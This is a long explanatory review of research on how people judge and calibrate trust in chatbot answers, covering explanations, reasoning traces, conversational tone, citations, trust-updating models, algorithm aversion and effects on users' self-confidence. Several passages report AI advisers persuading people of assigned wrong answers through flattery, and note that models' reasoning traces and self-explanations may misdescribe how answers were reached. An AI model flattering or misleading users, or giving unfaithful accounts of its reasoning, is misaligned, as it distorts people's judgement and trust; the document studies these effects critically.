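Readers make better use of a plain statement of doubt. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the reply began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers understood the difference, and their confidence rose with each step for all three models. Default explanations misled them because the wording did not reflect the model's uncertainty.

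Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence. Each participant had seen a random mixture of wordings, so the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match. In those ratings, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were narrower than with default explanations. This was a simulation, since no group of readers saw only matched wording. People who knew that the wording was informative might have paid more attention to it. Matched wording can also only convey what the internal confidence contains. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, that confidence was higher for the wrong one roughly one time in four.

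Matched wording did not help people choose better answers. Participants answered each multiple-choice question after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Someone who learns that answer B is doubtful still has to choose among A, C and D, and most participants didn't know enough to do so. Outside an experiment, though, doubt can prompt a person to look the answer up.

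### Explanations and visible reasoning

Products built on reasoning models often show users the model's written steps, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of them. A trace looks like a careful student's work. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing a trace helps people catch mistakes.

The participants were high school graduates, who would understand the vocabulary of a hard physics, chemistry or mathematics problem but usually could not solve it. Each saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 participants, and each group saw different material alongside the answers. For yes-or-no judgements like these, discrimination is the average of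 the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.53 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.60 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 0.58 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.60 |

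Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, but their figures support a weaker claim. Readers who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, as would be expected if the trace were informative. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and this was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Only the combination of arguments for and against clearly moved acceptance of right and wrong answers in opposite directions, and that result also needs a larger study.

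None of the five groups could reliably spot wrong answers. Even readers who saw arguments on both sides accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The best score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.60, about the same as Steyvers and colleagues found with different questions and older models.

Participants also judged answers less accurately when they said that a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of these answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. Participants called the one-sided arguments helpful most often, in 83% of cases compared with 57% for the traces, but a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not have described how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers. Even a model's own trace may not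 accurately describe the computation behind its answer.

### Conversational manner

A chatbot's manner also affects trust. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news report on the experiment (McVerry, 2026).

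Liao and Sundar explain the effect by a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotion. People are less likely to apply this rule when a machine has a conversational style. Every participant received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether the style adds as much trust to true statements. The researchers chose the style independently of the content, as a developer also can, and a friendly tone chosen this way is no evidence that a statement is true.

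Flattery may work in a similar way. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them for up to five minutes with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Of the strategies advisers used, flattering the participant was most strongly associated with success, although flattery has no bearing on whether an answer is correct.

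### Citations and the chance to check

A citation is a different kind of cue because a reader can follow it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For some participants, the addresses came from a search for pages relevant to the answer, and for others they were picked at random from searches on earlier participants' questions.

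Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones, so some readers noticed that something was wrong. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

Trust was lower when readers checked the citations. Answers with random citations that the reader had checked scored 7.55 on average, not reliably different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This does not establish that checking corrected misplaced trust, because readers chose when to check and may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues expected checking to go with lower trust, since they treat monitoring as a sign of distrust. They did not score the answers for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether citations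 helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that doubt comes before checking. The researchers varied the features of AI search results and recorded which results people wanted to verify. People were more inclined to verify a result if they were already sceptical of it, and less inclined if it named a highly credible source. Cues meant to encourage verification did not increase it. Naming a reputable source can therefore make people less inclined to check whether that source supports the answer.

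Liao and Sundar tested verification in their experiment on the health assistant. Some participants had no way to verify the information, and some saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a verification button, which was either optional or required to continue. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When verification was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. Similarly, 42% of the people who saw citations in the citation experiment checked at least one, although they checked only 10% of answers. People may be willing to check once but not for every answer.

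The lower trust was appropriate because all the information was false, but a button that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result. To show that a verification button helps people tell true statements from false ones, researchers would have to offer it with true statements as well and check that trust in those does not fall.

### Why cues from human conversation fail

Between people, fluency, detail and confidence are imperfect signs of knowledge. Someone who explains a tax rule clearly and at length has usually had to learn it. A person who doesn't know tends to hesitate, keep the answer short or change the subject, partly because inventing details is hard and being caught is embarrassing. Descartes went further and held that the apt use of words in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, according to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropomorphism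 in the age of Large Language Models*.

Detail is much weaker evidence of accuracy when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. A model can produce a paragraph of false detail as easily as a paragraph of true detail, and the risk of embarrassment doesn't deter it.

Training may weaken the connection further. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so post-training on human preferences would make models write them whether or not the answer is right. They also suggest that after writing an answer, a model continues with the words most likely to follow, which usually support the answer. Both ideas fit the results, but their experiments did not test them.

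People can know all this and still respond to a chatbot as they would to a person. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent and responsive language "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest that knowing the writer is a computer program may not prevent this impression. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so they did not discount advice for coming from a machine. This does not show that they preferred machines as such, because the AI may have argued better.

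Length can mislead people about human writing too. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even though they contained no more information. But human reviewers have to spend time writing every extra page, which limits how much unsupported detail readers see, whereas a chatbot can add it to every answer.

### What knowledge and intuition add

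The readers discussed so far mostly knew little about the question. Readers who know something about it can better test the AI's answer by comparing it with their own.

Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. Those who claimed to know wrote their answer down before seeing the AI's. Among people who then saw the AI's answer without an explanation, those who had claimed to know judged it correctly 80% of the time, compared with about 47% for the other two groups. None of the explanations tested improved the judgement of people who lacked the knowledge by that much. The groups were small, and some participants may have claimed knowledge they didn't have, but the 33-point difference is much larger than any difference between the types of explanation.

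In Steyvers and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had a discrimination of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and there was no evidence of a real difference. This is compatible with Palod and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because they asked about a particular problem, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked about a whole subject, such as high school physics. A person may feel confident in physics but have no idea how to answer a particular question. Steyvers and colleagues' sample also probably included few real experts, since the median participant expected to score only 30% to 45% on four-option questions, where guessing would earn 25%.

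Knowledge also gives some protection in an argument. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Jones and colleagues found that advisers did better arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. With less confident participants, advisers did about equally well with either.

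People who enjoy effortful thinking were also the best at resisting persuasion in those experiments. But resisting persuasion is different from telling right answers from wrong ones. In one exchange that Jones and colleagues reproduce, a participant keeps a wrong answer despite a correct explanation from the AI. People can also be confident without knowing the answer. When the researchers tried out their questions on 90 students, average confidence was 64% but average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing between the two options.

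There is less evidence for intuition, meaning a sense that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. Readers' discrimination of about 0.6 shows that they pick up a little from the text. The judgements on reasoning traces suggest that a bad impression may be more informative than a good one, since most of the answers whose traces readers found unhelpful were wrong. A muddled explanation can be a sign that the model has made a mistake, but wrong answers can also come with clear explanations.

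Some users decide whether to trust an answer by how much they know about the subject. A respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people adjust their trust, said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in areas where they had no knowledge. It is sensible to look for another source in those areas, because that is where readers are worst at spotting errors. But rejecting the answer for that reason is too strict. Under the reliance rule, a person who could only guess and has no other source should still accept the answer of an AI that is usually right.

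## How trust changes with experience of errors

Someone who can't judge a chatbot's answer when they read it may still find out later whether it was right. For example, their code may fail to run, the museum may turn out to be closed, or a colleague may spot a mistake. Over weeks of use, their trust can come to reflect how often the chatbot has been right.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the process with two counts. One, α, grows each time the machine succeeds, and the other, β, grows each time it fails. Trust is the first count as a share of the total:

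trust = α / (α + β)

The starting counts represent what the person believed before using the machine. Large starting counts represent a firm belief, which takes more evidence to change. The formula gives the mean of a Beta distribution, so this is called a Beta model.

Suppose a person starts with a count of one success and one failure, which is a trust of 0.5, and then sees 18 more successes and 1 more failure. If a failure counts as much as a success, trust rises to 19/21, or 0.90. If a failure counts four times as much, the failure count (β) is 5 instead of 2, and trust rises to 19/24, or 0.79.

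Even when successes and failures are weighted equally, a failure changes trust more than a success does once trust is high. After the 18 successes, trust was 0.95. Another success would have raised it by about 0.002, while the failure lowered it by 0.045, 19 times as much. A sharp drop in trust after an error therefore doesn't prove overreaction.

Extra weight on failures matters more in the long run. If the machine has a constant reliability r, and successes and failures have the weights w<sub>s</sub> and w<sub>f</sub>, trust settles at

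r × w<sub>s</sub> / (r × w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) × w<sub>f</sub>)

If successes and failures count equally, trust settles at r, the proportion of the time the machine is right. If failures count four times as much as successes, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.69 and remains miscalibrated however long the person uses it.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had rated their trust after each of 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. Failures generally affected trust more than successes did. The model fit poorly for four participants, who reported very low trust almost throughout, and for some others, whose trust swung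 too widely.

The drones' reliability was constant, each result was clearly a success or a failure, and participants learned the result immediately. Chatbot users rarely have any of these advantages.

### Rare, clustered and unnoticed errors

If an assistant gets 1% of answers wrong, and each answer is equally likely to be wrong, about 60% of people who use it 50 times will see no errors (0.99^50). If their trust is the share of answers that were right, starting from a count of one right and one wrong, it will be 51/52, or 98%, close to the assistant's true accuracy of 99%. But an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time has an 8% chance of making no errors in 50 uses, and people who see no errors from it will also reach 98%. At the 1% error rate, a person would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

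Luck can also lead people who use the same product to trust it differently. If someone's first answer is wrong, their trust falls from 0.5 to 0.33, or to 0.17 if each failure counts four times. They may give up on an assistant that someone else, after 50 good answers, considers almost infallible.

Past experience is a worse guide to reliability when errors cluster in one kind of question, as they do when a chatbot lacks some type of fact. Suppose 2% of a person's questions are difficult, and the assistant gets half of those wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is still 1%, and the chance of 50 uses without an error is still about 60%. More than a third of users won't have asked any difficult questions in those 50 uses. If their work changes and they begin to ask only difficult questions, they will start with 98% trust in an assistant that now gets half their questions wrong.

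Seeing an error doesn't help much if the user keeps a single count for all questions. After 49 right answers and 1 wrong one, trust is 96% if right and wrong answers count equally, and 91% if a wrong answer counts four times as much. At 91%, trust is 9 points too low for ordinary questions and 41 points too high for difficult ones. The user needs a separate count for each kind of question, but the count for difficult questions grows slowly because, on average, only one use in 50 involves one.

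All these figures assume that users notice every error, but users count an unnoticed error as a success. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its user catches half of its mistakes, trust with equal weights settles at 95%. On hard questions, users may catch fewer than half, since readers in the experiments on reasoning traces accepted about half of the wrong answers even when asked to judge them.

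This partly justifies weighing failures more heavily than successes. Someone who catches only one in four mistakes, but counts each caught mistake four times, ends up with 91% trust in the assistant that is right 90% of the time. Their overall trust is about right, but it doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

People also catch fewer errors once they trust a machine, because they monitor it less closely when it usually works. This is called automation complacency. If the user who caught half of the mistakes starts catching only a fifth, their trust will drift from 95% towards 98% even though the assistant has not changed. Changes in reliability ought to keep people alert, but only if they notice them. A chatbot's reliability varies a great deal from one question to the next, but its wrong answers read much like its right ones, so a person who has stopped checking may not notice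 these changes.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have found both that people avoid algorithms that outperform them and that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and used details such as test scores and interview quality to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the actual results, some saw how their own forecasts compared, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

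The statistical model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. Participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their example is a driver who isn't bothered by picking a slow route but becomes reluctant to use a satellite navigation system that makes the same error.

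Some loss of confidence is reasonable here. Forecasts of a student's success are seldom exact, so anyone who expected near-perfect predictions should have trusted them less after seeing the results. But participants who saw both sets of forecasts judged the forecasters wrongly against each other. They had evidence about which forecaster was better, and seeing it made them less likely to choose that forecaster.

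Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

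The experiments measured weight on advice, which is how far people moved from their first guess towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when the same number was labelled as other people's. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. Researchers who tried to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

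The two findings are compatible, mainly because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen no forecasts also chose the statistical model more often than the human. On this reading, people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it after seeing errors.

The studies also differ in what they compared the algorithm with. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly compared it with the participant's own judgement, which people tend to favour over anyone's advice. People typically move their estimates about a third of the way towards another person's, when moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Favouring one's own judgement can't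 be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the same aversion when the human forecaster was a stranger.

Visible errors do not always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which participants continued to prefer a computer's arguments after seeing it err. In Logg and colleagues' own last experiment, professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

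These experiments used simple formulas and numerical estimates, and participants in the aversion studies saw each forecast beside the true result. Chatbot users may never see a false statement checked against the facts. If visible errors cause the aversion, people may take longer to lose their initial high opinion of chatbots than of a forecasting formula.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

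Nobody can test an assistant on every question, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

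For most pairs of questions drawn at random, participants didn't change their estimate. When they did generalise, they responded more to failure. A program trained on the judgements put the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one pair, a right answer about basic colours was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a revision more likely.

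A person who fails at something elementary will probably fail at the advanced version too, but this inference is less reliable for language models. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found in 2024 that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, where those ideas don't hold. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2, an older model, which worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong.

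A more capable assistant can be wrong more often in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one assistant that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. Users of the second see it solve multivariable problems and assume that it can also solve single-variable ones. If they ask it 100 questions of each of the three types, it gets the 100 single-variable questions wrong, although it can answer everything the first assistant can.

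Vafa and colleagues also report that GPT-4, the strongest of eight real models they compared, matched people's expectations best when the consequences of mistakes were minor and worst when they were very serious. I think the second result shows less than it seems to. When the consequences are most serious, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. This was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The score doesn't depend on how many mistakes each model makes, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm. The beliefs used to calculate it are also a program's predictions after a single example, and the models are long out of date. The result does suggest that people were no better at foreseeing the stronger model's mistakes.

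Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed 240 participants across three tasks. Each participant did ten rounds of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures, in varying order. In every round, they could answer themselves or let a simulated assistant answer, then saw the correct answer. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, which participants had to discover for themselves.

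Participants carried their trust in the AI over from one task to the next. When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task made no further difference once the researchers accounted for the participant's estimate at the end of that task.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational, since the three tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict to me. The participants were dealing with one assistant and didn't know that its accuracy had been set separately for each task, so they could reasonably treat its performance on grammar as evidence of its general quality. This carry-over is still risky, because real assistants can be just as uneven, and a good impression from an easy task will raise trust in a task where the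 assistant is weak.

Within each task, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. Suppose a person expects 70% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. After ten grammar rounds with three right answers, they should expect 50%. If they moved only half as far, they would still expect 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%. The researchers inferred how firmly participants held their beliefs partly from participants' guesses about how they would react to a right or a wrong answer. Noise in those guesses could make updating look slower than it was, although several versions of the analysis gave similar results.

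Slow updating can be consistent with the sharp loss of confidence in the studies of algorithm aversion, because the slow rate is an average over successes and failures. A person can underreact to both and still react more strongly to failures.

Participants were more likely to hand a question to the assistant when they expected it to be right, and less likely when they were confident in their own answer. Those with more general trust in automation started with higher estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

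### Learning what an AI's confidence means

A user who can't keep count of the AI's errors on every kind of question might learn to read its stated confidence instead. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this when the stated confidence is misleading. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw moving coloured dots, the AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and its confidence. They then said whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their answer was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

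The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, answers with confidence above 50% were more likely right than wrong. This threshold was 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
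|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that consistently overstated or understated its confidence about as well as they learned to use one whose confidence scores were accurate. Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people adjust two beliefs, one about how far to trust the AI in general and the other about how much its confidence scores mean. Participants facing the overconfident AI came to trust it less overall but paid more attention to the differences between its scores.

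Participants who saw reversed confidence had a much harder time. About 44% of them were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. By the end, participants in the reversed version had mostly stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned to treat it as a bad one.

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, fifty rounds were enough for people to learn to correct the AI's confidence because those rounds contained about 25 errors, each revealed immediately. At an error rate of 1%, a person would need about 2,500 uses to see that many, so everyday use may not provide enough feedback. The confidence scores in the experiment were also unusually informative. An ideal observer could have used them to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, and few chatbots give users such a clear signal.

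### What people say and what they do

Many people say that mistakes haven't reduced their trust in AI. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, in the winter of 2024–25. Among those who used language models, 68% said they had experienced a hallucination. Asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight decrease and 31% a large one.

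Some respondents said their trust was "unchanged" because they had been sceptical from the start and had little to lose, while others thought occasional errors were acceptable when most answers were good. A few people reported losing trust not through experience but because they first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." For this person, one example mattered more than all their past use, probably because it showed that they might have missed errors in earlier answers.

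About 11% said that they adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted the information completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. This respondent seems to have been describing how much they would rely on an answer without checking it, rather than how accurate they expected it to be. It is sensible to check more when more depends on an answer, even though the stakes don't change how likely it is to be right.

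The participants were recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email, and they reported their changes of mind from memory, so these percentages are a poor guide to the wider population.

The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it. In a British survey by the Association of Online Publishers, reported by The Brussels Times, 26% of users said they clicked on a chatbot's sources to verify its answer, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. Publishers have an interest in how many readers click through to their sites, but the low figure for chatbots fits the experiment on citations, in which participants rarely checked them.

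In the British survey, people often relied on a familiar source's name instead of checking what the chatbot said. When they recognised the source as trustworthy, 90% believed the chatbot, compared with 25% when the source was neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The survey also found that 37% of respondents didn't realise that AI can make errors. People who don't expect errors have little reason to look for them, and may then take having found none as evidence that the AI is reliable.

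When people rarely check an AI's answers, someone who says their trust is unchanged may have seen the AI's mistakes and allowed for them, or may have missed most of them. To tell these cases apart, a questionnaire would have to cover how often people check and what they find.

### Restoring trust after an error

In the Beta model, more successes normally restore lost trust. The person who saw 18 successes and then a failure had a trust of 0.95 before the failure. Returning to 0.95 takes another 19 successes if successes and failures count equally, and 76 if a failure counts four times as much as a success. A person who stops using the system after the failure never sees those successes, so their trust can stay too low indefinitely.

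A person's apology may show that they regret a mistake and will take more care. But a chatbot can apologise whether or not it made a mistake, and apologising doesn't make its next answer more accurate. If an apology alone restores a user's trust, the user has become more trusting without any new evidence about the chatbot's reliability.

An explanation of an error can help if it is true and tells the user where to expect the next one. Someone who learns why a chatbot miscounted letters can trust it less on spelling without trusting it less on everything else. A vague statement that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell users where to expect them, and a chatbot's explanation of its own error may be false.

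The value of a correction depends on whether it changes a single answer or repairs the underlying fault. A chatbot that changes a wrong answer under pressure may fix the immediate problem, but it may also abandon a right answer under pressure. If the developer repairs the underlying fault, the old record becomes a poorer guide to the new system, so it is sensible to hold the old belief less firmly. For example, halving the counts of past successes and failures leaves trust at 0.79, but ten further successes would then raise it to 0.89 instead of 0.85.

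Giving people some control over an algorithm can make them willing to rely on it again, even if the algorithm hasn't improved. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which participants could earn money by forecasting, either on their own or with an imperfect algorithm. They were willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This renewed reliance doesn't necessarily mean that they expected the algorithm to be more accurate.

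This was useful because the algorithm performed better than the people who were avoiding it. Guo and Yang suggest that a household robot could detect when its owner's trust falls and use "trust recovery strategies" to regain it. In one of their examples, the robot misses a change to a medical appointment. The owner's lower trust might then be justified, and regaining it without fixing the calendar would make the owner more likely to miss the next appointment.

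## What AI help does to confidence in one's own judgement

Errors change how much people trust an AI, but whether they rely on it also depends on how much they trust themselves. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that people operating an automated system tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves to do the job.

AI help can also change people's confidence in their own judgement. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time on their own, knows it, and relies on an assistant they expect to be right 75% of the time. If their self-confidence rises to 80% without their accuracy improving, they will reject advice that is better than their own answers. If it falls to 50%, they will defer even to an assistant they expect to be right only 60% of the time.

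Experimenters who ask "How sure are you?" measure confidence in unaided work if they ask before the AI's answer appears, and confidence in work done with AI if they ask afterwards.

### Bad advice and self-blame

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues of how people's self-confidence changes as they make decisions with an AI's advice. Participants' self-confidence rose after positive feedback on a decision and fell after negative feedback. When the AI became less accurate, more of the joint decisions were wrong, and the resulting negative feedback made participants less confident in themselves, even though the AI had caused the additional errors.

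Chong and colleagues also found that people were more likely to accept the AI's advice when their self-confidence was low. Together, the two results suggest a vicious circle in which bad advice makes people doubt themselves and so accept more bad advice.

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, by contrast, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes relied on it less. The difference may be due to whom people blame. Participants saw the algorithm's forecasts beside the true results, so its errors were obvious. When a person makes a decision after taking advice, a wrong result could be due to the advice or the person's own judgement.

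Someone who accepts bad advice from an AI has made a mistake in choosing when to rely on it, so some self-blame is fair. But that mistake is poor evidence of how well they work alone. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time alone keeps following an assistant whose accuracy has fallen to 50%. Half of their decisions will be wrong, and if they take that as a measure of their own ability, they will underestimate it by 20 percentage points.

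### Self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that people's self-confidence can change even when they aren't told whether they or the AI was right. The experiment asked 270 people in the United States to judge, from details such as age, occupation and education, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 judgements alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. In the middle block, they gave their own answer and confidence level before seeing the AI's answer, so the main measure throughout was confidence in unaided work.

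The AI was right on 80% of its 40 questions, and its average stated confidence was 80.4%. Participants answering alone were right on 64% of questions.

Li and colleagues measured how far each participant's average confidence was from the AI's. The distance shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations when the AI joined in. In the last block, with the AI gone, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants' accuracy did not change, so better or worse judgement does not explain the change in their confidence.

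The AI advised some participants and acted as a partner to others, with the more confident of the two answers counting. The rest only watched it make decisions. The researchers found no reliable difference between the AI's three roles. Earlier experiments had found that the confidence levels of two people working together also converge, and that the effect can last after they stop. Li and colleagues think people imitate the confidence they observe, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

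Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and their self-confidence shifted less than that of the group without feedback. By the last block, their remaining shift was small enough to be due to chance, while the other group still showed a clear one. From the feedback, people could see how accurate they were, which gave them something better to go by than the AI's confidence. This is also a reason to expect that people can learn to judge their own confidence better.

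For most participants, moving towards the AI's confidence meant moving further from their own accuracy. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, and raising their confidence to 76% increases that to 12. Only 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so matching it would bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. The other 44 were underconfident, so a rise helped until their confidence matched their accuracy.

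Overconfidence can make people rely on AI too little. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time, and the AI's confidence in its answer is 74% and accurate. The person would accept that answer if they were 72% confident in their own, but at 76% they would keep their own and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Consistent with this, among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those whose self-confidence was less well calibrated rejected its right answers more often, accepted its wrong answers less often, and made fewer correct final decisions. These are correlations, though, and people who judge themselves badly may differ in other ways.

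Every participant saw the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed without it. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's confidence came down while others who started below it went up, which rules out a general rise in confidence. But people with an unusually high or low average in one block tend to be closer to the middle in the next, and this alone could produce some of the same pattern. Averaging over 40 answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The evidence for the effect of feedback is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to receive it.

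The adviser version also measured confidence in work done with AI, because its 90 participants rated their confidence again after seeing the advice. Their average confidence was about 8 points away from the AI's for their first answers and 3 points away for their final answers. Participants seem to have adopted the AI's confidence along with its answer, because the gap was about 3 points when their final answer agreed with the AI's and nearly 7 points when it did not.

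### Confidence in work done with AI

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI's stated confidence was accurate, so people who adopted its answers had good reason to adopt its confidence in them. Chatbot users have to judge for themselves how well they and the chatbot perform together.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. Participants got 13.0 problems right on average. Afterwards, they estimated that they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of 3.5 points that the paper rounds to four.

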